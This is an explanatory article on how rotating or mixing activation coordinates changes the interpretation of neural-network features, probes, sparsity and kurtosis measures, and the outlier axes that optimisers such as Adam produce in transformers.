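# How the choice of basis affects the reading of features in neural networks

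## What changes and what stays the same when coordinates are rotated

A neural network is a computer program made up of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. The list that a layer produces for one input, such as a sentence or a photograph, is its *activation vector*, which may have thousands of entries. No programmer decides what these entries mean, because training adjusts the network's weights only to make the outputs good. Interpretability researchers try to work out the meanings afterwards. In the simplest method, they take one entry at a time, look at which inputs make it large, and name it, for example, "French text" or "dog".

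That method assumes that the entries on the list are the right numbers to read. Geometrically, an activation vector is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. The entries are the point's *coordinates*, which measure its position along a set of directions called a *basis*. A different basis gives the same point different coordinates. For example, a surveyor can record a tree's position in metres north and east of a gate, or in metres along and away from a wall that runs diagonally across the field, and both pairs of numbers describe the same place.

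A *rotation* is a change of basis by an orthogonal matrix, a square table of numbers Q for which QQᵀ = I. (Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged.) This definition includes mirror reflections. Rotations keep all lengths and angles the same. *Mixing* is a change of basis by any invertible matrix, so it may also stretch and shear the space. Both changes can be reversed exactly, so neither loses information, but a reading of the features that holds before either change may not hold after it.

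### Features, neurons and sparsity

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network is thought to represent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions in activation space. The activation vector is then a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", as if gender were a direction. A feature's direction need not lie along a coordinate axis. If it does, so that one coordinate carries one feature, the feature is *axis-aligned*.

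A *neuron* is one coordinate of a layer taken just after an elementwise nonlinearity, a function that acts on each entry separately. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero. The transformer, the design behind current language models, has neurons in the hidden layers of its MLP blocks. It also has a *residual stream*, a running vector that every block reads from and adds to. The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons in this sense.

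Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network represented only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon. Rotating the coordinates cannot give each of the five features its own axis, because there are only two axes.

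Much of the case for reading single coordinates rests on sparsity. A vector is *sparse* when few of its coordinates are far from zero, so it can be described briefly, for example as "this input is French and mentions a dog." The simplest measure of sparsity is the number of nonzero entries. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, call it unsuited to most practical settings, because a tiny entry counts as much as a large one and a trace of noise makes every entry nonzero. The sum of absolute values avoids this problem. If two vectors have the same Euclidean length, the one with the smaller sum is sparser. The lengths must match because doubling every entry doubles the sum without making the vector any less sparse.

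Kurtosis does not change when a vector is rescaled. For the entries x of one activation vector, with mean μ, *From Attention to Activation* (2024) defines it as the average of (x − μ)⁴ divided by the square of the average of (x − μ)². Entries drawn from a Gaussian score about 3, and a vector with a few entries much larger than the rest scores far higher. Because of the fourth power, one or two very large entries can determine the score. Hurley and Rickard tested 15 measures against six requirements, and only the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, met all six. One of the requirements is that the score must fall when part of a large entry is moved to a small one.

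### From one large coordinate to a thousand small ones

Rotating the vector (3, 0) by 45 degrees gives (3/√2, 3/√2), or about (2.12, 2.12). Its length is still 3, but the number of nonzero entries rises from one to two, and the sum of absolute values rises from 3 to about 4.24. For a vector with n entries, this sum always lies between the length and √n times the length. The 45-degree rotation reaches the upper limit, so no other angle gives a larger sum. Because rotation preserves length, the sums before and after can be compared as measures of sparsity. Mixing can change the length, so a smaller sum doesn't necessarily mean a sparser vector. For example, a matrix that halves every coordinate halves the sum but leaves the number of nonzero entries unchanged.

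The effect grows with dimension. In 1,024 dimensions, a random rotation spreads a vector with a single nonzero coordinate of size 1 over all 1,024 entries, each typically about 0.03 in size (1/√1,024 is 1/32). The sum of the entries' absolute values rises from 1 to about 25, and their kurtosis drops from about 1,022 to about 3. The vector's length stays 1, and the rotated entries alone give no sign that the vector originally had only one nonzero coordinate.

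The contrast weakens as more coordinates become active. With ten active coordinates of size 1, the sum goes from 10 to about 81, an eightfold rise instead of 25-fold. With about 650 active, nearly two-thirds of the total, a random rotation leaves the sum roughly unchanged. By this measure, a basis stands out only if the vectors are sparse in it.

Engineers who compress language models use this. Storing activations in very few bits works badly if one entry is much larger than the others, so they rotate the vectors first and undo the rotation afterwards. In *SpinQuant* (2024), a random rotation brought the kurtosis of activations to about 3 in every layer. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, the hidden-layer outputs of the MLP blocks had an average excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 222.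 After rotation by a Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same magnitude, it was −0.06. The error from rounding to four bits fell from 37.8% of the signal's power to 2.6%.

Heavy tails in a real network's activations can depend on the choice of axes and disappear when the axes are rotated. They don't necessarily indicate meaningful features, because a coordinate that is very large on every input also raises kurtosis, just as one that activates on French text does.

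### What happens to a reading

Suppose that a two-dimensional layer represents two independent yes/no features, A and B, each present half the time. The first coordinate is 1 when A is present and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for B. Rotating by 45 degrees turns the four possible vectors into these:

| Features present | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
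| A only | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| B only | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

Before the rotation, the first coordinate fully determines A. Afterwards, the best threshold on either coordinate predicts A with 75% accuracy. The second coordinate equals 0.71 on half of all inputs, and A is equally likely to be present or absent in those, so no rule that uses this coordinate alone can do better. The first coordinate is ambiguous in the same way when it equals 0.

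Rotation preserves the information about whether A is present. The two rotated coordinates add up to 1.41 whenever A is present and 0 whenever it is absent, so a *linear probe*, a classifier that thresholds a weighted sum of coordinates, still detects A with 100% accuracy if it can use both coordinates.

Other methods that examine one coordinate at a time go wrong in ways that are harder to spot. A researcher who collected the inputs with the highest values on each rotated coordinate would find "A without B" for the first and "A together with B" for the second, which both look like plausible concepts. *Ablation*, which here means setting a coordinate to zero to see what the network loses, also misleads. Zeroing the first original coordinate removes A and leaves B unchanged, but zeroing the first rotated coordinate makes an input with only A identical to an input with only B. Both become (0.5,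 0.5) in the original coordinates.

Both rotated coordinates are also polysemantic, even though there is no superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 45-degree rotation to show this. The two feature directions stay at right angles, and reversing the rotation restores the original code. The paper therefore defines superposition as overlap between feature directions from which some decoder can still recover the features, without reference to how neurons behave. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) also allows for polysemantic neurons in a layer with no more features than dimensions. A polysemantic neuron is thus weak evidence of superposition unless there is an independent reason to treat the neuron axes as meaningful.

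Shi and colleagues' definition gives the same result after any rotation, but not always after other invertible linear transformations. A shear, for example, can tilt two perpendicular directions towards each other so that they overlap. Whether features outnumber dimensions is a more robust criterion, because no invertible matrix changes either number.

### Why full linear probes survive

The 100% score in the example was no accident of the angle. A linear probe on coordinates z computes a score aᵀz, the sum of the coordinates weighted by the entries of a. Let the rotated coordinates be Qᵀz, and rotate the probe's weights in the same way, to Qᵀa. The new score is

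(Qᵀa)ᵀ(Qᵀz) = aᵀQQᵀz = aᵀz,

because QQᵀ = I. Every linear probe therefore has a rotated twin that gives the same score on every input. Mixing works too, with a different twin: if the new coordinates are Mz, the weights (M⁻¹)ᵀa do the job.

For every linear probe on the original activations, there is an equivalent probe on the rotated ones, but whether training finds it depends on the penalty usually used to keep the probe's weights small. A penalty on the squared weights is the same before and after a rotation, so training finds the equivalent probe. A penalty on absolute values, which pushes the probe to use few coordinates, depends on the axes, so training can find a different probe. If the coordinates are mixed by an invertible linear map that doesn't preserve lengths, even the squared penalty can lead to a different probe.

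Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, argue that probes should have this robustness. Suppose two language models give identical output scores on every input. If the final hidden vectors span their space and the output matrices have full rank, then one model's hidden vectors are exactly an invertible linear map of the other's. A model's behaviour therefore does not determine the coordinates of its last layer. Lee and Kondor conclude that a probe family meant to reveal the representation itself should be stable under such changes of coordinates. They prove that the only stable families with a finite number of parameters are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, with linear probes as the degree-one case. In their numerical check, full quadratic probes kept the same scores in new coordinates to machine precision, while probes restricted to a few terms did not.

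The theorem applies to the final readout, where the network only takes weighted sums. It does not show that coordinates are arbitrary in a hidden layer where the nonlinearity is applied to each coordinate separately.

### Good reconstruction fixes a subspace, not its axes

An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses its input to a short code and rebuilds the input from it. In the linear version, a matrix W with k perpendicular columns of length 1 serves as decoder and Wᵀ as encoder. An activation vector h gets the code z = Wᵀh, and the rebuilt vector is WWᵀh. Now replace W with WQ, for any k-by-k orthogonal matrix Q. The rebuilt vector becomes

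WQ(WQ)ᵀh = WQQᵀWᵀh = WWᵀh,

the same as before on every input. Reconstruction error and explained variance (the share of the data's variation that the rebuilt vectors capture) stay put. The code does not: it turns from z into Qᵀz. Training for good reconstruction settles which k-dimensional subspace the autoencoder keeps, and leaves the axes within it free.

A small training choice can restrict the freedom to rotate coordinates without anyone noticing, as happened in research on linear autoencoders. In *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, Plaut (2018) compressed 784-pixel images of handwritten digits to 16 numbers. The columns of the trained decoder looked nothing like the data's principal directions, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, taken in order. Yet a standard factorisation of the decoder matrix recovered those directions almost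 exactly, up to sign. Plaut offered a proof that this must happen, then withdrew it as erroneous.

Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, traced Plaut's result to a penalty on squared weights, a common choice, in Plaut's implementation. Without the penalty, the encoder can be multiplied by any invertible matrix and the decoder by its inverse without changing the output. With the penalty, only rotations leave the loss unchanged. The factorisation can then find the principal directions, but the 16 code numbers are still an arbitrary rotation of the principal components.

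In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain an experiment by combining two facts, that probes rotate with the data and that the decoder can rotate without penalty. They trained the small language model Pythia-160M on its own output for five generations and compared it with a copy trained on real text. They inspected the activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation vector from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. The original sparse autoencoders fitted each generation worse than the last, but fine-tuning them on the new activations restored most of the lost reconstruction quality.

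Across 35 classification tasks, however, probes limited to the top one, two or five dictionary entries still did worse than in the control, while probes on all entries did about as well as in the control. This is the same pattern as the 75% and 100% in the toy example, now in a trained model. The information was still present, but less of it was in any single entry.

Rotation may not be the cause, though. A sparse autoencoder is not linear, and its sparsity constraint rules out most rotations. Gupte and colleagues offer the argument only as proof that good reconstruction can coexist with scattered information, not that it must. In their second model, Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning largely repaired the sparse probes as well. The results for each lineage also come from a single training run.

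### Which measurements depend on the axes

Neuroscientists have long separated the same two kinds of measurement. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, distinguish the *tuning* of single neurons (how each one's activity varies with the stimulus) from the *geometry* of the whole population (the distances between its responses to every pair of stimuli). Tuning determines geometry, but many different sets of tuning curves produce the same geometry, and a rotation turns one set into another. If noise is equal in all directions, the geometry determines how well a decoder can tell any two stimuli apart. It doesn't show whether a few selective neurons carry the distinction or thousands share it.

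The common measurements on neural networks divide in the same way:

| Measurement on activation vectors | After rotation | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between vectors | Same | Can change |
| Angles between feature directions | Same | Can change |
| Variance explained by a linear reconstruction | Same | Can change |
| Best accuracy of a linear probe on all coordinates | Same | Same |
| Sparsity (nonzero count, absolute sum, kurtosis) | Can change | Can change |
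| Accuracy of a probe on one coordinate | Can change | Can change |
| Top-activating examples of one coordinate | Can change | Can change |
| Effect of ablating one coordinate | Can change | Can change |

The results in the last three rows can change under rotation because they identify their target by its position in the list of coordinates. After a rotation, ablating "coordinate 7" ablates something else, but a researcher who ablates a direction, written as a vector, can rotate that vector along with the data and get the same result. How to choose these directions is still an open problem.

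### What could single out a basis

An interpretation of a single coordinate depends on both the network and the chosen basis. It tells us about the network only to the extent that something other than the researcher's convenience singles out that basis. The data may do this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if inputs tend to activate one coordinate at a time, most rotations destroy this sparsity, which distinguishes the sparse basis from most others.

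In the two-feature example, when A and B are each present 5% of the time, the 45-degree rotation raises the average sum of absolute values by 38%. At 50%, it raises the sum by only 6%. Above about 59%, the rotated axes have the lower sum, so a search for sparsity that minimises this sum would return them instead of the true axes. For some data, no set of axes is better than any other. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe two neurons whose responses trace a perfect circle as a stimulus turns. Rotation leaves the circle unchanged, and each new coordinate is as well tuned as the old ones, but to a different angle.

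The network itself may also single out a basis, because a function that acts on each entry separately treats the network's own axes differently from all others. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that the axes of 12 language models match those of other models slightly better than randomly rotated axes do. The data and the network may favor different bases, since the basis in which the data look sparsest may not be one that the network computes in.

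## Finding out whether a network favours particular axes

A researcher can check for favoured axes first in the architecture, which requires no data, and then in the trained network. If a change to the weights can exactly undo a rotation, the architecture does not favour the original axes over the rotated ones. Training can still favour particular axes, so the trained network needs a separate test. In a transformer's residual stream, the architecture favours no particular axes, but the trained network does.

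### Rotating the residual stream

A transformer block multiplies the residual stream x by a reading matrix W, computes some vector h from the result, and adds Uh to the stream, where U is a writing matrix. Suppose that Qx takes the place of x, for some orthogonal matrix Q. If WQᵀ replaces W, the block receives

WQᵀQx = Wx,

the same numbers as before. If QU replaces U, the stream after the block is

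Qx + QUh = Q(x + Uh),

which is the old stream, rotated. The matrices at the two ends of the network need the same treatment. The embedding matrix supplies the first vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. The new network has different weights but gives the same output on every input. van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, compares this redundancy to the gauge symmetries of particle physics, where many mathematical descriptions fit one physical system.

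The argument so far works for any invertible matrix in place of Q, with its inverse in place of Qᵀ, but normalisation narrows the choice to rotations. Before each block, RMSNorm divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries, which equals the vector's length divided by √d, where d is the stream's dimension. A rotation preserves length, so applying it before or after this division gives the same result. Other invertible matrices can change the length by different factors for different inputs, and no fixed matrix can correct for that.

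RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. This step depends on the axes, but it is linear, so the scales can be multiplied into the reading matrix W before the rotation. LayerNorm, an older version, also subtracts the mean of the entries, which is linear too and can be built into the writing matrices. A trained network with either kind of normalisation therefore has an exact equivalent for every rotation of its residual stream. During training, however, the scales are separate parameters, one per coordinate, and they may lead the network to favour its axes.

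In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) checked that rotating a model's residual stream leaves the model equivalent on real hardware, where rounding errors might spoil the equivalence. They trained a language model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional residual stream, using a version of RMSNorm with one scale for all coordinates. They then multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its transpose. This changed the loss, which had been about 3.02, by far less than retraining the model from a different random start does.

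### Rotating the vectors inside an attention head

Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, have a similar freedom. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how strongly the first token attends to the second. The head then takes an average of the value vectors, weighted by attention, and multiplies it by an output matrix.

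*GLF-Q* (2026) works through the algebra for image models. If the same orthogonal matrix R multiplies every query q and key k, the dot product stays the same:

(Rq)ᵀ(Rk) = qᵀRᵀRk = qᵀk.

The values can have a different rotation from the queries and keys, because rotating every value rotates their average in the same way, and the output matrix can undo this. Queries and keys, like values and the output matrix, also allow changes other than rotations. For example, tripling the queries and dividing the keys by three leaves the output unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that this rescaling makes the gradient of one weight matrix larger and the other smaller, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change while the function stays the same. In a head of this kind, a single coordinate of a query, key or value has no fixed meaning.

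Many language models, including the Llama series, restrict this freedom with rotary position embedding (RoPE). RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. In the notation of *GaugeQuant* (2026), the matrix Θₘ applies these two-dimensional rotations to the query at position m, and Θₙ applies them to the key at position n. A rotation R leaves the attention scores unchanged only if applying it before Θ gives the same result as applying it after. Rotating one pair by a fixed angle meets this condition, because rotations in the same plane can be applied in either order, but mixing two pairs that rotate at different rates does not.

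*The Geometry of Semantic Space* (2026) notes that RoPE leaves the queries and keys with one free angle per pair of coordinates. The values keep a full rotation in each head. For a head with 128 coordinates, the queries and keys therefore have 64 free angles instead of the 8,128 of a full rotation. RoPE favours particular planes but no axis within a plane, so it makes sense to interpret the seventh pair of coordinates together, but not the first coordinate of that pair alone.

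Grouped-query attention reduces the freedom further because several heads use the same keys, so their queries must all rotate together. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) gives the count as one rotation per group instead of one per head.

A measurement can avoid the problem if no allowed change of basis affects it. In *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, Bento (2026) uses only a model's weights to derive such a number, ρ, for how strongly an attention head can respond to RoPE. Across four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, ρ had a rank correlation between −0.55 and −0.74 with a measure of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

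### Why an elementwise function fixes the axes

*Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) attributes the freedom in attention heads to the absence of any elementwise nonlinearity between the query, key and value projections. An MLP block has one between its first and second matrices. ReLU turns the vector (0, −1) into (0, 0), but if the 45-degree rotation from the two-feature example comes first, the vector becomes (0.71, −0.71), and ReLU turns that into (0.71, 0). To make up for the difference, a later matrix would have to turn (0, 0) into (0.71, 0), which is impossible because every matrix sends the zero vector to itself.

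Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes a later matrix can repair. Let σ be a function that acts on each coordinate separately. An invertible matrix A is allowed if there is an invertible matrix B such that

σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x.

Applying A before σ has the same effect as applying B after it. The next layer can then cancel B, so the network's output stays the same. The matrices A for which such a B exists make up the *intertwiner group* of σ.

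Finding B takes one line. Putting each basis vector in turn into the equation gives σ(A) = Bσ(I), where σ acts on every entry of the matrix, so B = σ(A)σ(I)⁻¹ whenever σ(I) has an inverse. The harder part is finding every A that works for all inputs. Godfrey and colleagues did this for six functions:

| Function | Allowed changes before it (A) | Matching change after it (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (no nonlinearity) | Any invertible matrix | A |
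| Sigmoid, eˣ/(1 + eˣ) | Reordering | A |
| ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling | A |
| Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them | Reordering and positive rescaling | A |
| Gaussian bump, proportional to exp(−x²/2) | Reordering and sign flips | A with its minus signs removed |
| Power, xᵈ with d of 2 or more | Reordering and any nonzero rescaling | A with every entry raised to the power d |

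None of the five nonlinear functions allows a change of basis that mixes two neurons. The only rotations they allow reorder the neurons, in some cases with sign flips.

For ReLU, one can also work out where the neuron axes are from the intertwiner group, the set of changes the layer allows, without knowing how the neurons are stored. Each neuron axis has a ray, the half-line from the origin in the positive direction. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the intertwiner group of ReLU consists of exactly those matrices that map this set of rays to itself. They also prove that any other finite set of rays with this property must lie along the neuron axes, in the positive or negative direction. This is because the group contains matrices that stretch a single coordinate by any positive factor. A ray with more than one nonzero coordinate would tilt to a different angle for each factor, so a finite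 set could not contain all the resulting rays.

The theorem concerns what the layer computes, and it holds for random weights as well as trained ones. It gives a reason to look at neurons first, but it doesn't show that the network's features lie along them. Godfrey and colleagues call it a potential justification for the practice of interpreting single neurons. They tested that practice separately by counting how many units in image networks match human concepts before and after a rotation.

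They also ran a simpler check of the algebra on a five-layer network that classifies the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes with about 87% accuracy. They changed one layer's output just before the ReLU, using either a random reordering and positive rescaling or a random rotation. They then froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. Across ten random seeds, rotation reduced accuracy significantly more than reordering and rescaling did. Because the later layers were retrained the same way in both cases, this difference fits the prediction that later layers can undo a reordering and rescaling but not a rotation.

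The classifier had no residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. These connections require the changes at the layers they join to match, and Godfrey and colleagues found no equivalent rule for points inside a residual block. Their analysis also leaves out the effects of training. For example, weight decay penalises large weights, so it can favour one of two networks that compute the same function but have differently scaled weights.

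### Gated units

Many current language models use SwiGLU, a gated design, in their MLP blocks. The block multiplies its input separately by two matrices, "gate" and "up", to produce two vectors. It applies SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, to each entry of the gate vector, then multiplies the result entry by entry with the up vector. A third matrix, "down", maps the product back to the residual stream.

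SwiGLU multiplies the gate and up vectors entry by entry, so neuron 7's gate value multiplies only neuron 7's up value. Rotating the up vector would pair each gate value with a mix of many neurons' up values. SwiGLU therefore has neuron axes, as ReLU does, but the rescaling it allows along each axis is slightly different from ReLU's. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients*, if the gate is fixed, multiplying a neuron's up weights by a constant and dividing its down weights by the same constant leaves the network's function unchanged.

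The rescaling also works with negative constants, so even the sign of a SwiGLU neuron is a convention. A researcher can compare one neuron's activation across inputs, but a neuron that reaches 10 isn't necessarily more active than one that reaches 2. To compare neurons, a researcher should at least multiply each activation by the length of that neuron's vector of down weights, because the rescaling leaves the size of this product unchanged.

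### Whether training follows the function's axes

An elementwise activation function gives a layer special axes, but training could ignore them. To test whether it does, Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, trained small autoencoders on images using activation functions that act along chosen directions instead of the standard coordinates. If activations cluster around the standard axes only because those axes are standard, changing the function's directions should not move the clusters.

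To measure the clustering, Bird sweeps a cone through the plane containing two of the function's special directions and calculates the share of activation vectors inside the cone at each angle. This share rises each time the cone passes a special direction if the vectors cluster around those directions, and stays flat if they are spread evenly across directions. In one network, with 24 neurons and 48 special directions, the cone included every vector within about 26 degrees of its centre.

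The count was low throughout before training, but afterwards it rose and fell in step with the activation function's directions. In networks whose function used other directions, Bird found no clustering around the standard axes. To remove other likely causes, Bird trained the networks using plain gradient descent with momentum and no normalisation. No activation function came directly before the layer being studied, so the clustering could not simply be the result of a function squashing the values.

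This is good causal evidence for small autoencoders. Even there, the alignment was uneven. At its peak, the cone captured around 90% of the data in some planes and almost none in many others. Bird lists optimisers, normalisation, regularisation and the initial weights as other possible sources of special axes. Their relative strength is unknown, and all of them are present at once in a large language model.

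### The kurtosis test

The residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity, so its coordinates should be arbitrary. Yet Tim Dettmers had found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than in any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues tried to explain why these outliers lay along single coordinates.

One test computes the kurtosis of each activation vector's entries and averages it over many tokens. If no basis is special, each feature should lie along a random direction. One way to draw a random direction is to draw every entry from a Gaussian and rescale the vector to length 1. An activation vector is a weighted sum of such directions, so each of its entries is a weighted sum of Gaussians, which is also Gaussian. The kurtosis should therefore be about 3, however sparse the features are.

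In the 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was far above 3. It fell to almost exactly 3 when Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same vectors, so the heavy tails were specific to the model's own axes. They also counted the coordinates that exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once over about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had between 20 and 60, or 2% to 5% of its 1,280 dimensions.

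LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the heavy-tailed activations, because it treats coordinates separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with the single-scale RMSNorm, which works the same way in every rotated basis. The model performed just as well, and its activations were at least as heavy-tailed as before. Rounding was another possible cause, since computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, and keeping large features in separate coordinates might reduce the loss.

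To test this, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. In the shared-rotation model, every block used the same rotation, so all the blocks computed in one basis while the stream carried its vectors in another. In the independent-rotations model, each reading and writing step had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the original, so it is unlikely that the standard axes were needed for precision.

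In both models, the kurtosis of the residual stream was almost exactly 3. But Elhage and colleagues found that the shared-rotation model's vectors, once rotated to enter the blocks, had tails about as heavy as the original model's, so the special axes had moved to the basis in which the blocks compute. In the independent-rotations model, the vectors entering the blocks had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. A single layer seems to have a small effect, and the large outliers appear when all the layers share a basis.

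This left the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. Elhage and colleagues named Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, as the likely cause, but did not claim to have proved it.

### What the optimiser contributes

The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the weights' coordinates rotates the step and changes nothing else. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Every weight then moves by a similar amount, even if its gradient is small.

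If the gradient for two weights is (1, 0.01), SGD steps almost entirely along the first axis, while Adam's first step has equal size in both coordinates, in proportion to (1, 1). If the coordinates are first rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about (0.70, 0.71), and Adam again steps in proportion to (1, 1). Rotated back, this step is in proportion to (1.41, 0), which lies along the first axis. Changing only the coordinates has therefore turned Adam's step by 45 degrees.

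Later experiments varied the optimiser. *S2D* (2026) cites a comparison in which the excess kurtosis of models trained with Adam quickly passed 100, while that of models trained with SGD stayed much lower. *From Attention to Activation* tried five optimisers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. One of them, OrthoAdam, rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule to the result, and rotates the step back. All five models used single-scale RMSNorm and a modified attention function that lets a head attend to nothing.

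| Optimiser | Kurtosis of the residual stream | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (divides by the squared-gradient average, without momentum) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others, so comparing them with the Adam models isn't quite fair. OrthoAdam is a better test because its models trained for the same time as the Adam models and reached almost the same perplexity. With OrthoAdam, the heavy tails disappeared.

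The optimiser and the normalisation can each produce heavy tails without the other. In *From Attention to Activation*, combining OrthoAdam with LayerNorm raised the kurtosis to 188, and combining it with the usual RMSNorm, which has one scale per coordinate, raised it to 381. Elhage and colleagues saw no improvement when they changed only the normalisation because they were still using Adam. Restoring the standard attention function also raised the kurtosis, to 323. In the longer runs with OrthoAdam and standard attention, most of the effect was at the first token of the text, where kurtosis averaged 446, against 20 at the other positions.

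In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues found the same pattern at a larger scale. They used Muon, an optimiser that factors each weight matrix's gradient into UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns and Σ is diagonal, and steps along UVᵀ. Rotating the gradient rotates the step the same way, so Muon has no preferred axes.

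In models with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, the excess kurtosis was about 1,819 with Adam and still 1,575 with Muon. It fell to 0.04 only when the Muon model also used a single scale for normalisation and a learned matrix between the token embeddings and the rest of the network. Adam still trained the embeddings, and the matrix allowed their outliers to spread over many coordinates. The model with all three changes averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks before compression, against 41.5 for the Adam model. A longer run, on a trillion tokens, also stayed free of outliers.

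Smaller changes to Adam have smaller effects. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced the growth in kurtosis, as did raising Adam's epsilon from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. Epsilon is a small constant in the denominator of Adam's rule, and a larger value makes the step sizes depend less on each weight's own history. The effect of raising epsilon is what we would expect if this weight-by-weight rescaling causes the outliers.

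The choice of optimiser seems to matter less once a model already favours particular axes. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon with Adam for fine-tuning, in which an already trained model learns a particular task. Across eight benchmarks, activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two, and about equal on the other two.

*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model with Adam after rotating all its weights together. It found Adam highly sensitive to the rotation, which appears to conflict with OrthoAdam's success. A full rotation matrix would have had 125 million rows, so the paper shuffled the weights, divided them into blocks and applied a smaller rotation matrix to each block. This mixes weights from different parts of the network, whereas OrthoAdam rotates each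 weight matrix's gradient separately. Adam may need separate step sizes for different parts of a network but not for single coordinates of the residual stream.

### What a high score and a score of 3 leave open

High kurtosis that disappears under rotation shows that some axes are special to the trained network, but not what they represent. According to *From Attention to Activation*, the same coordinates of the residual stream are outliers whatever the input, which suggests that they don't represent any property of the text. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links the outlier coordinates in BERT, an older language model, to how often tokens occur in the training data. Frequency is a real property, but it's far from the kind of single concept researchers hope to find on an axis.

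The outliers also seem unnecessary for good performance. The models of Park and colleagues suggest this, as does *TWEO* (2026), which adds a training penalty that directly suppresses outliers. The penalty cuts the largest activations from over 10,000 to under 20, with performance comparable to an ordinary model's. However, a network that has already learned to use an outlier may still depend on it. Removing one or two outlier coordinates from BERT lowered its accuracy on a language task, so an ablation can show a large effect for a coordinate that another training run would never have produced.

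A few outliers can determine the kurtosis score, so it provides little information about the other coordinates, which may be no more meaningful than random directions. The score has limits even as a warning sign for compression. *Beyond Outliers*, also from 2026, trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimisers and found that kurtosis did not predict which optimiser's models would perform best after compression.

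A kurtosis of 3 is just as easy to misread. Elhage and colleagues note that it could also occur if the features' own activations were Gaussian, even with one feature on each axis. Sparse features can produce it too. If a third of the entries in an activation vector are 1 or −1, in equal numbers, and the rest are 0, the variance and the average fourth power are both 1/3, so the kurtosis is (1/3)/(1/9) = 3. The entries take only three values, a pattern that almost any rotation would destroy, but the test can't detect it. If all the entries were 1 or −1, the kurtosis would be 1, lower than in a random basis.

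The shared-rotation model is a real example of the same problem. Its residual stream scored 3, but the same vectors scored far higher in the basis its blocks used. The test applies to one basis at a time, so a low score rules out heavy tails only in that basis.

### Directions that depend on the prediction

A network might also organise its activations around directions that change from one input to the next. In a 2026 essay, Guda takes the reference direction from the model's prediction. If the model is about to produce the token "Paris", the direction is the row of the unembedding matrix for "Paris". Rotating the residual stream also rotates this row, so the angles between it and the activations stay the same. Any pattern Guda finds around this direction therefore can't be a side effect of the coordinates used to store the activations, unlike the outliers, which are.

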